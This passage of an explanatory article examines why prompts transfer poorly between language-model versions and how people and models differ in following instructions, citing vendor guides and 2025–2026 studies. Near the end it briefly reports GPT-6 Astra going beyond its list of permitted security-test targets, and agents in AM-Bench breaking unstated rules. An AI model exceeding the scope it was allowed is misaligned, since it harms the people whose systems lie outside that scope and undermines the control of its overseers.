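Changes to the instructions had even less consistent effects across models. On another set of questions, the researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives, and the average r² between two models' responses to the change was 0.09. An edit that fixes one model's mistakes may therefore fail to fix another model's mistakes, or cause new ones.

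Instruction tuning probably explains some of these differences. In the true-or-false test, the Qwen 2.5 base models hardly distinguished true statements from false ones at any size, while the instruction-tuned versions distinguished them more clearly as model size increased. Much of a model's response to such a prompt therefore comes from tuning, which each developer does differently.

### The case of "be concise"

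Many instructions in a working prompt are there to correct a habit of the model. The effect of "Be concise", for example, depends on how much the model would have written without it.

Suppose a developer wants replies of about 300 words, but the model usually writes 500. Adding "Be concise" shortens the replies by 40%, to 300 words. A newer model writes 320 words by default. If the instruction also shortens its replies by 40%, they fall to 192 words and may leave out something important. The new model follows the instruction just as well as the old one did, but its default replies were already close to the target length.

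The default length of replies from OpenAI's models has changed several times. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6 as more concise than GPT-5.5 by default, and cautions that "Be concise" can make some replies too brief. GPT-6 Astra then tended towards detailed replies with lists and tables, so OpenAI supplied a prompt for developers who wanted plainer prose. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise again, and OpenAI advises developers to revisit "be concise" when they switch to it. Someone who used the same prompt with all four versions might have needed that instruction for GPT-5.5, not for GPT-5.6, and again for GPT-6 Astra.

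For GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests specifying what a short answer must include, such as the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next step. Such an instruction should transfer to other models better than "Be concise", because it describes the desired reply instead of asking for one shorter than the model's usual length.

The same problem occurs with progress updates. Some earlier Claude models reported on their work so often that developers told them to save all findings for the final response. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* explains that this model writes fewer updates by default, so users may see nothing for minutes at a time. Anthropic recommends deleting the old instruction before adding one that asks for updates.

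### Examples and built-in reasoning

A prompt that helps one model answer immediately can hinder a model that already reasons. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles. The models received each position as text, along with the legal moves, and had to find every move of the solution.

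One of the optimizers left the instruction alone and added solved positions to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to 32.4%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.2% and Muse Spark 1.2's fell from 31.9% to 28.9%. With the original prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite wrote only about 14 tokens per move, while GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 1,500 and Muse Spark 1.2 about 8,200.

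These were the two largest losses, and they fit Wang and colleagues' finding that worked solutions can harm reasoning models. But reasoning may not fully explain the losses, since examples also slightly lowered the scores of two models that wrote very short answers. Effort settings don't transfer reliably either, because the same level can produce a different amount of reasoning on another model.

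### Experiments that disagree

The most direct way to test whether a prompt transfers is to give the finished prompt to another model unchanged. Three experiments from 2026 did this and got different results.

Chlenski and colleagues used GEPA to optimize a system prompt for each of their eleven models, then gave every prompt to the other ten. The task, from the ANLI dataset, was to decide whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points compared with the receiving model's score with the original prompt, or about six correct answers in 400. Models gave the same answer as before on about 90% of questions. Moving a prompt from one model to another could also have a different effect from moving one the other way.

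The chess results were more encouraging. Lesort and colleagues transferred prompts between models 49 times, which raised average accuracy in 31 cases, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. The best source was Jev 1.13, the model that returns a choice instead of text. Its prompt improved all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that DeepSeek averaged with the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain of any prompt on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

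Jev's prompt, which transferred unusually well, therefore accounts for seven of the 31 successes. Without it, 24 of 42 transfers helped and 16 hurt. The researchers also chose each prompt by its score on the puzzles they later used to test transfer, so the transfers may look slightly better than they would on new puzzles.

The third experiment used the examples that Alfageeh and colleagues had shortened by deleting as much text as possible. Six models allowed 30 possible transfers. At the lowest randomness setting, 22 transfers produced output in the required form, and these matched the intended answers 78.1% of the time on average. At the higher setting, 28 did, with an average of 75.1%. Counting the failed transfers as zero lowers the averages to about 57% and 70%.

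Very short prompts tended to transfer badly. Llama-3.3-70B's version, the shortest, averaged only about 49% on other models at the lowest setting. Qwen-2.5-32B's version, at about 63 tokens, worked on none of the other models. But at the higher setting, the search on the same model stopped at about 97 tokens, and that prompt worked on all five other models, averaging 93.4%. The longer version presumably kept something that the other models needed and Qwen didn't.

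A prompt made for one model can even work better on a second model than the prompt made for that second model. Qwen-2.5-72B matched the intended answers 90.8% of the time with the example shortened for it, and 100% of the time with the examples shortened for three other models.

### Task, baseline and type of prompt

These experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the chess study, the original prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move, plus instructions about the output format, so almost any sensible chess advice could improve it. Chlenski and colleagues started from a system prompt that already gave the three possible answers, which probably left less to gain. Alfageeh and colleagues tested whether a shortened prompt could still produce what the full one had produced, rather than looking for an improvement.

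Whether a prompt transfer counts as a success can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), researchers optimized prompts on three models that accept both text and pictures, then moved them to a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. The transferred prompts averaged between 71.5% and 73.1% on eight benchmarks. That was better than the 70.3% from a rival optimizer run directly on Qwen3.5-4B, but worse than the 75.0% from the researchers' own optimizer run on that model.

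Whether a prompt works on another model also depends on what the prompt says. Information about the task should help many models, but a correction for one model's habits may harm another. In *PromptEvolver* (2026), software searched for prompts that made an image generator reproduce a given picture. The prompts kept their advantage on two other generators, probably because a good description of a picture is useful to any model that generates images from text.

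In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), Qwen3-8B did much worse with a prompt optimized for another model. The task was to correct grammar with as few edits as possible. Qwen scored 50.74 before optimization, 52.28 with a prompt optimized for it, and 23.64 with one optimized for a Gemini model. The score, F0.5, combines the share of a model's corrections that are right with the share of errors it corrects, and gives more weight to the first. With the Gemini prompt, the share of errors corrected fell sharply. One possible explanation is that the prompt restrained a model that corrected too much, and so led the smaller Qwen model to leave most errors alone, much as "be concise" can make a terse model too brief. Batch size may also explain some of the drop, because Qwen received 15 texts at a time with the Gemini prompt but only five, the number that suited it best, with its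 own.

Two prompts for the same task can also transfer differently. *APO-DD* (2026) optimized prompts for sorting group chat messages into separate conversations on Qwen3.5-9B, then moved them to Gemma-4-12B. One version, labelled "task", still beat the starting prompt nearly always on Gemma. Another, labelled "chat", had consistently helped Qwen but usually did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma.

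Prompts may also transfer better between closely related models. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), ten system prompts written to make a small Qwen3 model's answers more varied also worked on two much larger Qwen3 models. Prompts from a Llama and a Mistral model gave the small Qwen model only 64% to 67% of the gain in variety that its own prompts did. A developer who cannot run a new search for prompts might still accept that substantial gain.

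Shortening a prompt does not always make it less portable. Shi and colleagues report that prompts from GRACE, an optimizer that shortens prompts, transferred better than those from other optimizers. The general advice in GRACE's prompts may suit many models, whereas Alfageeh and colleagues chose each deletion to suit a single model.

### What developers advise for each version

Developers' guides are useful evidence that models need different prompts, although they more often describe behaviour than measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against copying every instruction from an older prompt. Prompts for earlier models often spell out each step because those models needed more help to stay on track, but this detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI wants developers to start again with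 the smallest prompt that does the job. OpenAI's guide also puts role definitions back at the top of its recommended structure, after many people had dismissed them as outdated.

In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised GPT-5.6's scores by roughly 10% to 15%, while reducing total tokens by 41% to 66% and costs by 33% to 67%. OpenAI recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. The tests cover only one kind of work, and OpenAI tells readers to treat the ranges as a rough guide. The results don't show that a shorter prompt is always better, and OpenAI recommends keeping examples that fix a measured problem.

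Anthropic has made a similar change. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company explains that earlier Claude models sometimes needed to see an instruction more than once. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gives different models different system prompts. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words.

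Advice can also reverse between versions. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as proactive and suggests telling it which actions need the user's approval. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask, so OpenAI offers a prompt that tells it to carry on unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. Giving that prompt to GPT-5.6 would encourage the proactive behavior that OpenAI advised limiting.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to nine guides for its models and explains how each model differs from earlier ones. Where the general advice names a model, Anthropic tells developers to treat the technique as measured on that model and to retest it before using it on another. However, Anthropic expects prompts for Claude Fable 5 to work well on Fable 5.1 without changes, apart from a few differences, such as in progress updates.

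### Changes in Claude's system prompt

Developers also revise the system prompts of their own chatbots. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the formatting rules in two versions. The Fable 5.0 prompt allows lists only if the user asks for them or they are essential for clarity, and it requires reports and explanations to be in prose without bullet points unless the user wants a list. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, lists only have to help with clarity, and the rule about reports and explanations is gone. Both prompts ban bullet points when Claude declines a task.

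According to Breunig, system prompts have to keep up with changes in both the models' quirks and the product's design. The formatting rules fit this explanation well. The old rules would restrain a model that used too many lists, while Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 mentions the opposite problem, chat replies with too little structure. Copying the old rules into a prompt for the new model could make that problem worse.

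Other changes probably have little to do with a model's habits. Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the system prompts Anthropic publishes, found a long new section in the Fable 5.1 prompt that forbids reproducing song lyrics. A company might add such a rule for legal reasons, regardless of how the model behaves. A system prompt alone therefore doesn't show which rules another model would need.

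### A new model or a change under the same name

A developer who switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 can test the prompt first, but the model behind a name can also change while the name stays the same, which is harder to prepare for. Some model names are aliases, which send each request to whichever model the company has chosen. For example, "gpt-5.6" leads to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* warns that even versions within one family can produce different results. For any product that people depend on, it recommends requesting a snapshot by name, meaning a fixed version such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

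A snapshot keeps the model the same, but a company can still change a chatbot's behaviour by changing its system prompt. According to xAI, this happened with Grok in July 2025. People who use a chatbot through an app usually can't choose a snapshot or see when the system prompt changes.

Saved tests can help a developer find out why a prompt has stopped working. If the prompt still works with the old snapshot but fails under the alias, the model behind the alias has probably changed. If it works with both but fails in the company's app, the app's own instructions or settings are the more likely cause. The developer should run each test several times, since scores from three runs of the same prompt in the chess study had a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points.

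### Testing a prompt before migrating it

OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests after each change. Its advice for GPT-5.5 was to start with a minimal prompt and add only what proves necessary. A developer can combine the two approaches:

1. Collect typical tasks, including ones that caused trouble before, and set some aside for a final check.
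2. Run the old prompt on both the old and the new model.
3. Run a minimal prompt on the new model.
4. Remove instructions from the old prompt, or add them to the minimal one, and keep the changes that help.
5. Compare the best version with the old prompt on the tasks set aside, and check cost, speed and length as well as accuracy.

The third step is easy to skip. Suppose the old model gets 156 of 200 tasks right with the old prompt, and the new model gets 164 with the same prompt but 172 with a minimal one. The old prompt may now be making the new model perform worse, but a developer who only compared the two models on the old prompt would see an improvement and not notice the problem.

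The individual results show how strong that evidence is. Suppose the minimal prompt gets 14 tasks right that the old prompt got wrong, and gets six wrong that the old prompt got right. The difference is 14 − 6 = 8 tasks, and if the two prompts were equally good, its standard error would be about

√(14 + 6) ≈ 4.5 tasks

The lead is then about 1.8 standard errors, which is promising but could still be chance. Testing on more tasks would help show whether it is. The developer should also read the six new failures, because one might involve a rule that the product needs but the minimal prompt left out.

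As in automatic search, prompts should be tested on tasks set aside from tuning, because their gains may be smaller there. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 prompts that an optimizer had edited. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning, but by 5.2 points on others. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the tuning examples, nine also improved on the other examples, and the other three each got one more of those wrong.

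Developers should test each prompt in a new conversation. GPT-6.2 can lose access to its earlier reasoning if a developer edits previous messages or makes certain changes of model partway through a conversation, and its answers may get worse as a result. Anthropic warns that on Claude Fable 5.2, a request that sends back earlier reasoning can fail if the system prompt has changed since that reasoning was produced. A developer could easily blame the wording of a new prompt for a problem caused by switching to it mid-conversation.

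## How people and models differ when given the same instructions

Most of the experiments that found failures in prompting tested only models, so the idea that people would never make many of the same mistakes is a guess. Studies that tested both people and models have shown that some of these guesses were wrong.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompt templates for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly, with wording such as "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Misleading templates asked for a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates put unrelated text between the two sentences, such as a warning that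 bonito flakes spoil a stock if they boil too long.

GPT-3 and much smaller models learned the task as quickly with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. Misleading templates did some harm, but many models still performed well with at least one kind. Webson and Pavlick found little evidence that models used instructions as people do.

The models also had between four and 256 solved examples, which could have taught them the task regardless of the instructions in the template. Without examples, most models scored barely above chance. T0++, a model instruction-tuned on an unusually wide range of tasks, did respond differently to each kind of template.

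The study assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* with online workers, counting only each worker's answer to the first question. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentences for which the two possible tasks had opposite answers. In one item, workers read that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, then had to say whether "A female rabbit is called a buck" contained many similar words. A worker who compared the words would answer yes, while one who judged whether the sentence followed from the statement would answer no.

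People and models performed similarly when given irrelevant instructions. After reading a remark about Middle English inflections, people answered the inference task correctly 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++. A good score with an irrelevant prompt is therefore not evidence that a model treats instructions differently from the way people do.

People and models did respond differently to misleading instructions. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question. GPT-4 and T0++ always answered as if the prompt had asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, and GPT-3.5 did so 60% of the time. Across all ten misleading prompts, GPT-4 was the closest to people of the models, though its results varied a lot between prompts.

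### Doing the familiar task instead

Small models still have this problem. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked five Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to double the answer to a maths problem. They measured how often a model did the usual task anyway, counting only questions it could normally answer:

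failure rate = questions right under both instructions / questions right under the normal instruction

If a model normally gets 80 questions right, and still picks the right option on 60 of them when told to pick a wrong one, its failure rate is 75%.

On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) failed 96% of the time and the largest (27 billion) failed 4% of the time. Guessing at random among the four options would give a failure rate of about 25%, so the smallest model was clearly sticking to the usual task. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from about 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion. The instruction's wording also affected the failure rate, especially for medium-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion model's failure rate averaged 57% across three versions of the same instruction, with a standard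 deviation of 47 points.

The study had no human participants, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Reversing an answer takes an extra step, so a model that could write out its reasoning might do better.

The closest comparison of people with recent leading models uses riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and rides away on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 such riddles. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. They gave both versions of the riddles to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

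| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse when the trick was removed, though Gemini 3.1 Pro declined much less than the others. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for the missing trick. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of an original riddle, some models could complete many of them almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

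The conditions were not quite equal, because people had as long as they liked while the models answered with extended reasoning switched off. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar drop in 11 models on altered logic puzzles, and reported that prompting them to think first reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still fail such puzzles with extended reasoning switched on.

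### Keeping the same answer when the wording changes

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested whether people respond to a request in the same way when it is reworded, as they should if they understand it. They asked people to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variations. Ten people judged each text under each instruction, and five open models gave 100 answers each.

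For models, the table shows the average distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between the answers to the basic instruction and those to the changed one. The distance is zero when the answers have the same distribution. People's distances were large for every change, probably because ten answers per text are a noisy sample, so for people the table shows whether a statistical test found a shift. A dash means people did not receive that change.

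| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness: models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: models | Emotion: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different number of labels | 0.47 | Shift | – | – |
| Synonyms for the labels | – | – | 0.42 | Shift |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | Shift | 0.16 | No shift |
| Stronger or weaker labels | 0.33 | Shift | – | – |
| Added definitions | 0.27 | Shift | 0.11 | No shift |
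| Different order of labels | 0.27 | Shift | 0.21 | No shift |
| Capitalized labels | 0.25 | No shift | 0.15 | No shift |
| Typos in the labels | 0.23 | No shift | 0.25 | Shift |
| Request for an explanation | – | – | 0.18 | No shift |
| Request to be careful | 0.09 | No shift | 0.07 | Shift |
| Changed conjunction | 0.06 | No shift | 0.03 | No shift |

People's answers changed in eight of the 18 tests, when chance alone would produce about one change. New labels had the largest effect on both people and models, as expected, since changing the possible answers partly changes the question. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and a reversed list of labels affect people less than models. That may be true on average, but each did change people's answers on one of the two tasks. A request to be careful changed people's answers on the emotion task and hardly affected the models.

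Each person judged about 20 texts, but the test for people treats every answer as independent, so it may overstate how often their answers shifted. Each person also saw only one version of a task's instructions, so the study compares groups and can't show how often an individual would change an answer.

Survey researchers have long studied how wording affects people's answers. People may respond differently to "not allowed" and "forbidden", and they tend to favour options near the top of a written list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for five such biases and compared the results with earlier findings on people. No model matched people on all five. Every model also changed its answers significantly in response to some kinds of typo or scrambled letters, which had not affected people in earlier studies.

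Training on human feedback generally made the models less like people, because they became less sensitive to wording that biases people and more sensitive to typos. The models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

People and models are both sensitive to wording, but often to different changes in wording. The clearest evidence comes from tests of word-count instructions, where Zhan and colleagues found wordings that all their human judges read the same way but that models followed at different rates. Changing a prompt's format now affects leading models' average scores much less than it once did, although it can still change their answers to individual questions.

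### Inferring what the speaker wants

People often follow instructions by working out what the speaker must have meant. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how they do this. As *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) summarizes it, people expect each other to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims: say as much as the listener needs and no more, be truthful, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener assumes the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a meaning that fits.

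Cooperative reading explains how people handled the strange prompts. A warning about fish stock doesn't work as an instruction, so a cooperative reader looks for another reason why the page shows two sentences and the choices "Yes" and "No". A natural guess is that the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first. A question about similar words makes sense as it stands, so the reader has no reason to look for another task.

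In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues asked students 32 times whether a sentence was grammatical, and every sentence was. Without any feedback, one student began to suspect that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement". An experimenter learns nothing from a question whose answer is always yes, so the student looked for a more useful way to interpret it.

The altered riddles complicate the comparison between people and models. Someone who asks "How is this possible?" about a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday is breaking Grice's maxims, because the answer is obvious. A cooperative listener might well suspect a trick. The models' mistake could therefore come from inferring too much about the speaker's purpose, or from recalling a memorized riddle without considering that purpose. The link between remembering a riddle and failing its altered version favours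 the second explanation.

In security tests, GPT-6 Astra often went beyond its list of permitted targets until the researchers added a sentence ruling out everything else. Most people would take such a list to be complete, since a speaker who wanted to permit other targets would have named them. The model may have understood this implication and ignored it, but either way the researchers had to spell out what an employee would normally infer.

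Models differ in how much they infer. Anthropic lists literal instruction following among the traits of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and tells users to ask for anything they want beyond what the task strictly requires. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that a more general remedy, putting a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt, helps models understand implied meanings. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) finds that models still struggle to cooperate in the way Grice describes when the participants know different things, as a developer and a model usually do.

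*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) objects to applying Grice's theory to language models at all, because the theory depends on truth and on the rationality of human speakers, while the models are built around the probability of words. This is a good reason not to assume that a model works out implied meaning in the way Grice described. Developers can still use the theory to predict what a human reader would take from a prompt, and then test whether the model's output fits that prediction.

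### Asking when something is unclear

Models from 2025 and earlier rarely asked for clarification, even when they could recognize that a request was ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten such models questions like "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. But when given only the question, they nearly always answered it. Models from the Claude 3.5 family asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

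People don't always ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. Builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. One builder, told to place blocks on each side of "the previous one", guessed wrong and had to redo the work. A language model given the same conversation asked which block the speaker meant. Builders asked more often about the task itself, such as whether they were going to repeat a pattern, and the models asked fewer questions of that kind than the builders did.

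Guessing works in a game where the other person can correct a mistake at once, but an agent may work for hours before anyone looks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks with parts removed or made vague. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop with its tools. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the rules were unclear or missing, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended rules fell by 73.0 points.

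The agents sometimes asked for clarification, but nobody replied. To estimate the effect of a reply, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the average result for the same task, model and harness with complete instructions. By this estimate, replies would have allowed agents to finish some incomplete work, but most of the rule violations would have remained. An agent can detect that a file is missing but may have no reason to ask about a rule it was never given. A new employee could also break an unstated rule, and the study did not test people, so it does not show how much better they would do.

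Current agents can ask useful questions when their instructions tell them to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real software jobs, each worth at least $4,000 on the freelance site Upwork. Each agent questioned a simulated client about an incomplete request, then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, but 67% of its programs passed all the tests. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 were 84.3% and 60%. Understanding a client's answers is evidently not enough to deliver the software. Without results from freelancers doing the same jobs, it is hard to say how these scores compare with human work.

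Some agents also ask questions without being told to, so asking no longer clearly separates people from models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which Claude Code, during complex tasks, stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, how often an agent asked varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models.

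### Shared background

In Grice's account, listeners can work out an unstated meaning only if they know roughly what the speaker knows. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that the expectations listeners rely on to do this also cause misunderstandings when the two sides reason from different background assumptions. This can happen without carelessness on either side, because the most obvious meaning can be different for each.

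Before it receives a prompt, a model has a great deal of information about the world but normally none about a particular office. It lacks details such as the finance team closing its books on Thursdays or a certain client hating jargon. A new employee also starts without these details but picks them up by overhearing conversations and watching colleagues, often without anyone deciding to explain them.

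Agents can now fill part of the gap by reading files. But when Huang and colleagues left out information about which data to use, or made it vague, agents consumed an average of 66,600 more tokens than with complete instructions, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible sources. They still succeeded less often. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md supply some of the background in advance, but tests so far have found little gain in the number of tasks solved.

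### Remembering corrections

People and models can both learn from feedback within a single session. In the pilot by Webson and colleagues, the experimenters told one student to judge paraphrases but marked each answer according to the inference task. The student soon worked out what they were rewarding. Another student, given an instruction about grammar, never settled on a consistent interpretation. Few-shot examples can have a similar effect on a model because they show the intended task more clearly than the instruction does.

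An employee who is corrected usually remembers the correction later, but a model has it in the next session only if software puts it back into the prompt. Agents of 2026 reduce this difference by keeping notes in files. How well this works depends on the quality of the notes and on whether the agent reads the right one at the right time.

None of the experiments followed both people and models over days or weeks, so the size of the difference between them is unknown. It may be smaller than it seems for some kinds of instruction. Over a 50-turn conversation, models gradually stop following a rule such as avoiding pronouns, but a person might not manage to follow it either.

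### The brilliant new employee

Anthropic advises users to think of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who doesn't know their norms or ways of working. It also suggests testing a prompt by asking a colleague who knows little about the task to follow it. If the colleague would be confused, Anthropic expects Claude would be too.

Some evidence suggests that leading AI agents and leading people take similar skills. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, found that people who were good at leading a team of AI agents also tended to be good at leading people. The good leaders asked more questions and took turns more in conversation. However, the study concerns the leaders' skill and does not show that agents respond to a written instruction as employees do.

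The colleague test should be good at catching missing background. Someone outside the project will stop at an unexplained abbreviation, a reference to "the usual format" or two rules that contradict each other. The less the colleague knows, the better the test works, because a close teammate will fill in the gaps without noticing them. The test also works better if the colleague does the task. A person who only reads "create an analytics dashboard" may find it clear, but two people who try it will probably build different things.

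Checking whether a colleague would understand a prompt will miss faults that don't bother people. A colleague would understand both "exactly ten words" and "no length other than ten words", and would not notice a wrong chat template or a stray space. A colleague would have no trouble with a problem that looks like a famous riddle but isn't one. Only running the prompt on the model will reveal these failures, or show that an old instruction such as "be concise" makes a newer model's replies too short.

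A colleague's common sense can hide other faults in a prompt. If told to match a customer's tone, a colleague would still not repeat a racist insult, so the instruction would seem safe. A developer could ask the colleague to list everything they assumed while doing the task, then add the important assumptions to the prompt. But the colleague won't notice if the prompt leaves out a rule that an outsider could not guess, such as a ban on opening a certain folder, so someone who knows the rules has to check for missing ones.

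Automatic searches have found prompts that look like nonsense to people and still work, so a colleague's confusion doesn't always mean that a prompt will fail. But if a prompt that a person wrote confuses a colleague, that is a good reason to rewrite it. If the colleague understands the prompt, the developer still has to test it on the model, because the colleague has checked only that it makes sense to a person.
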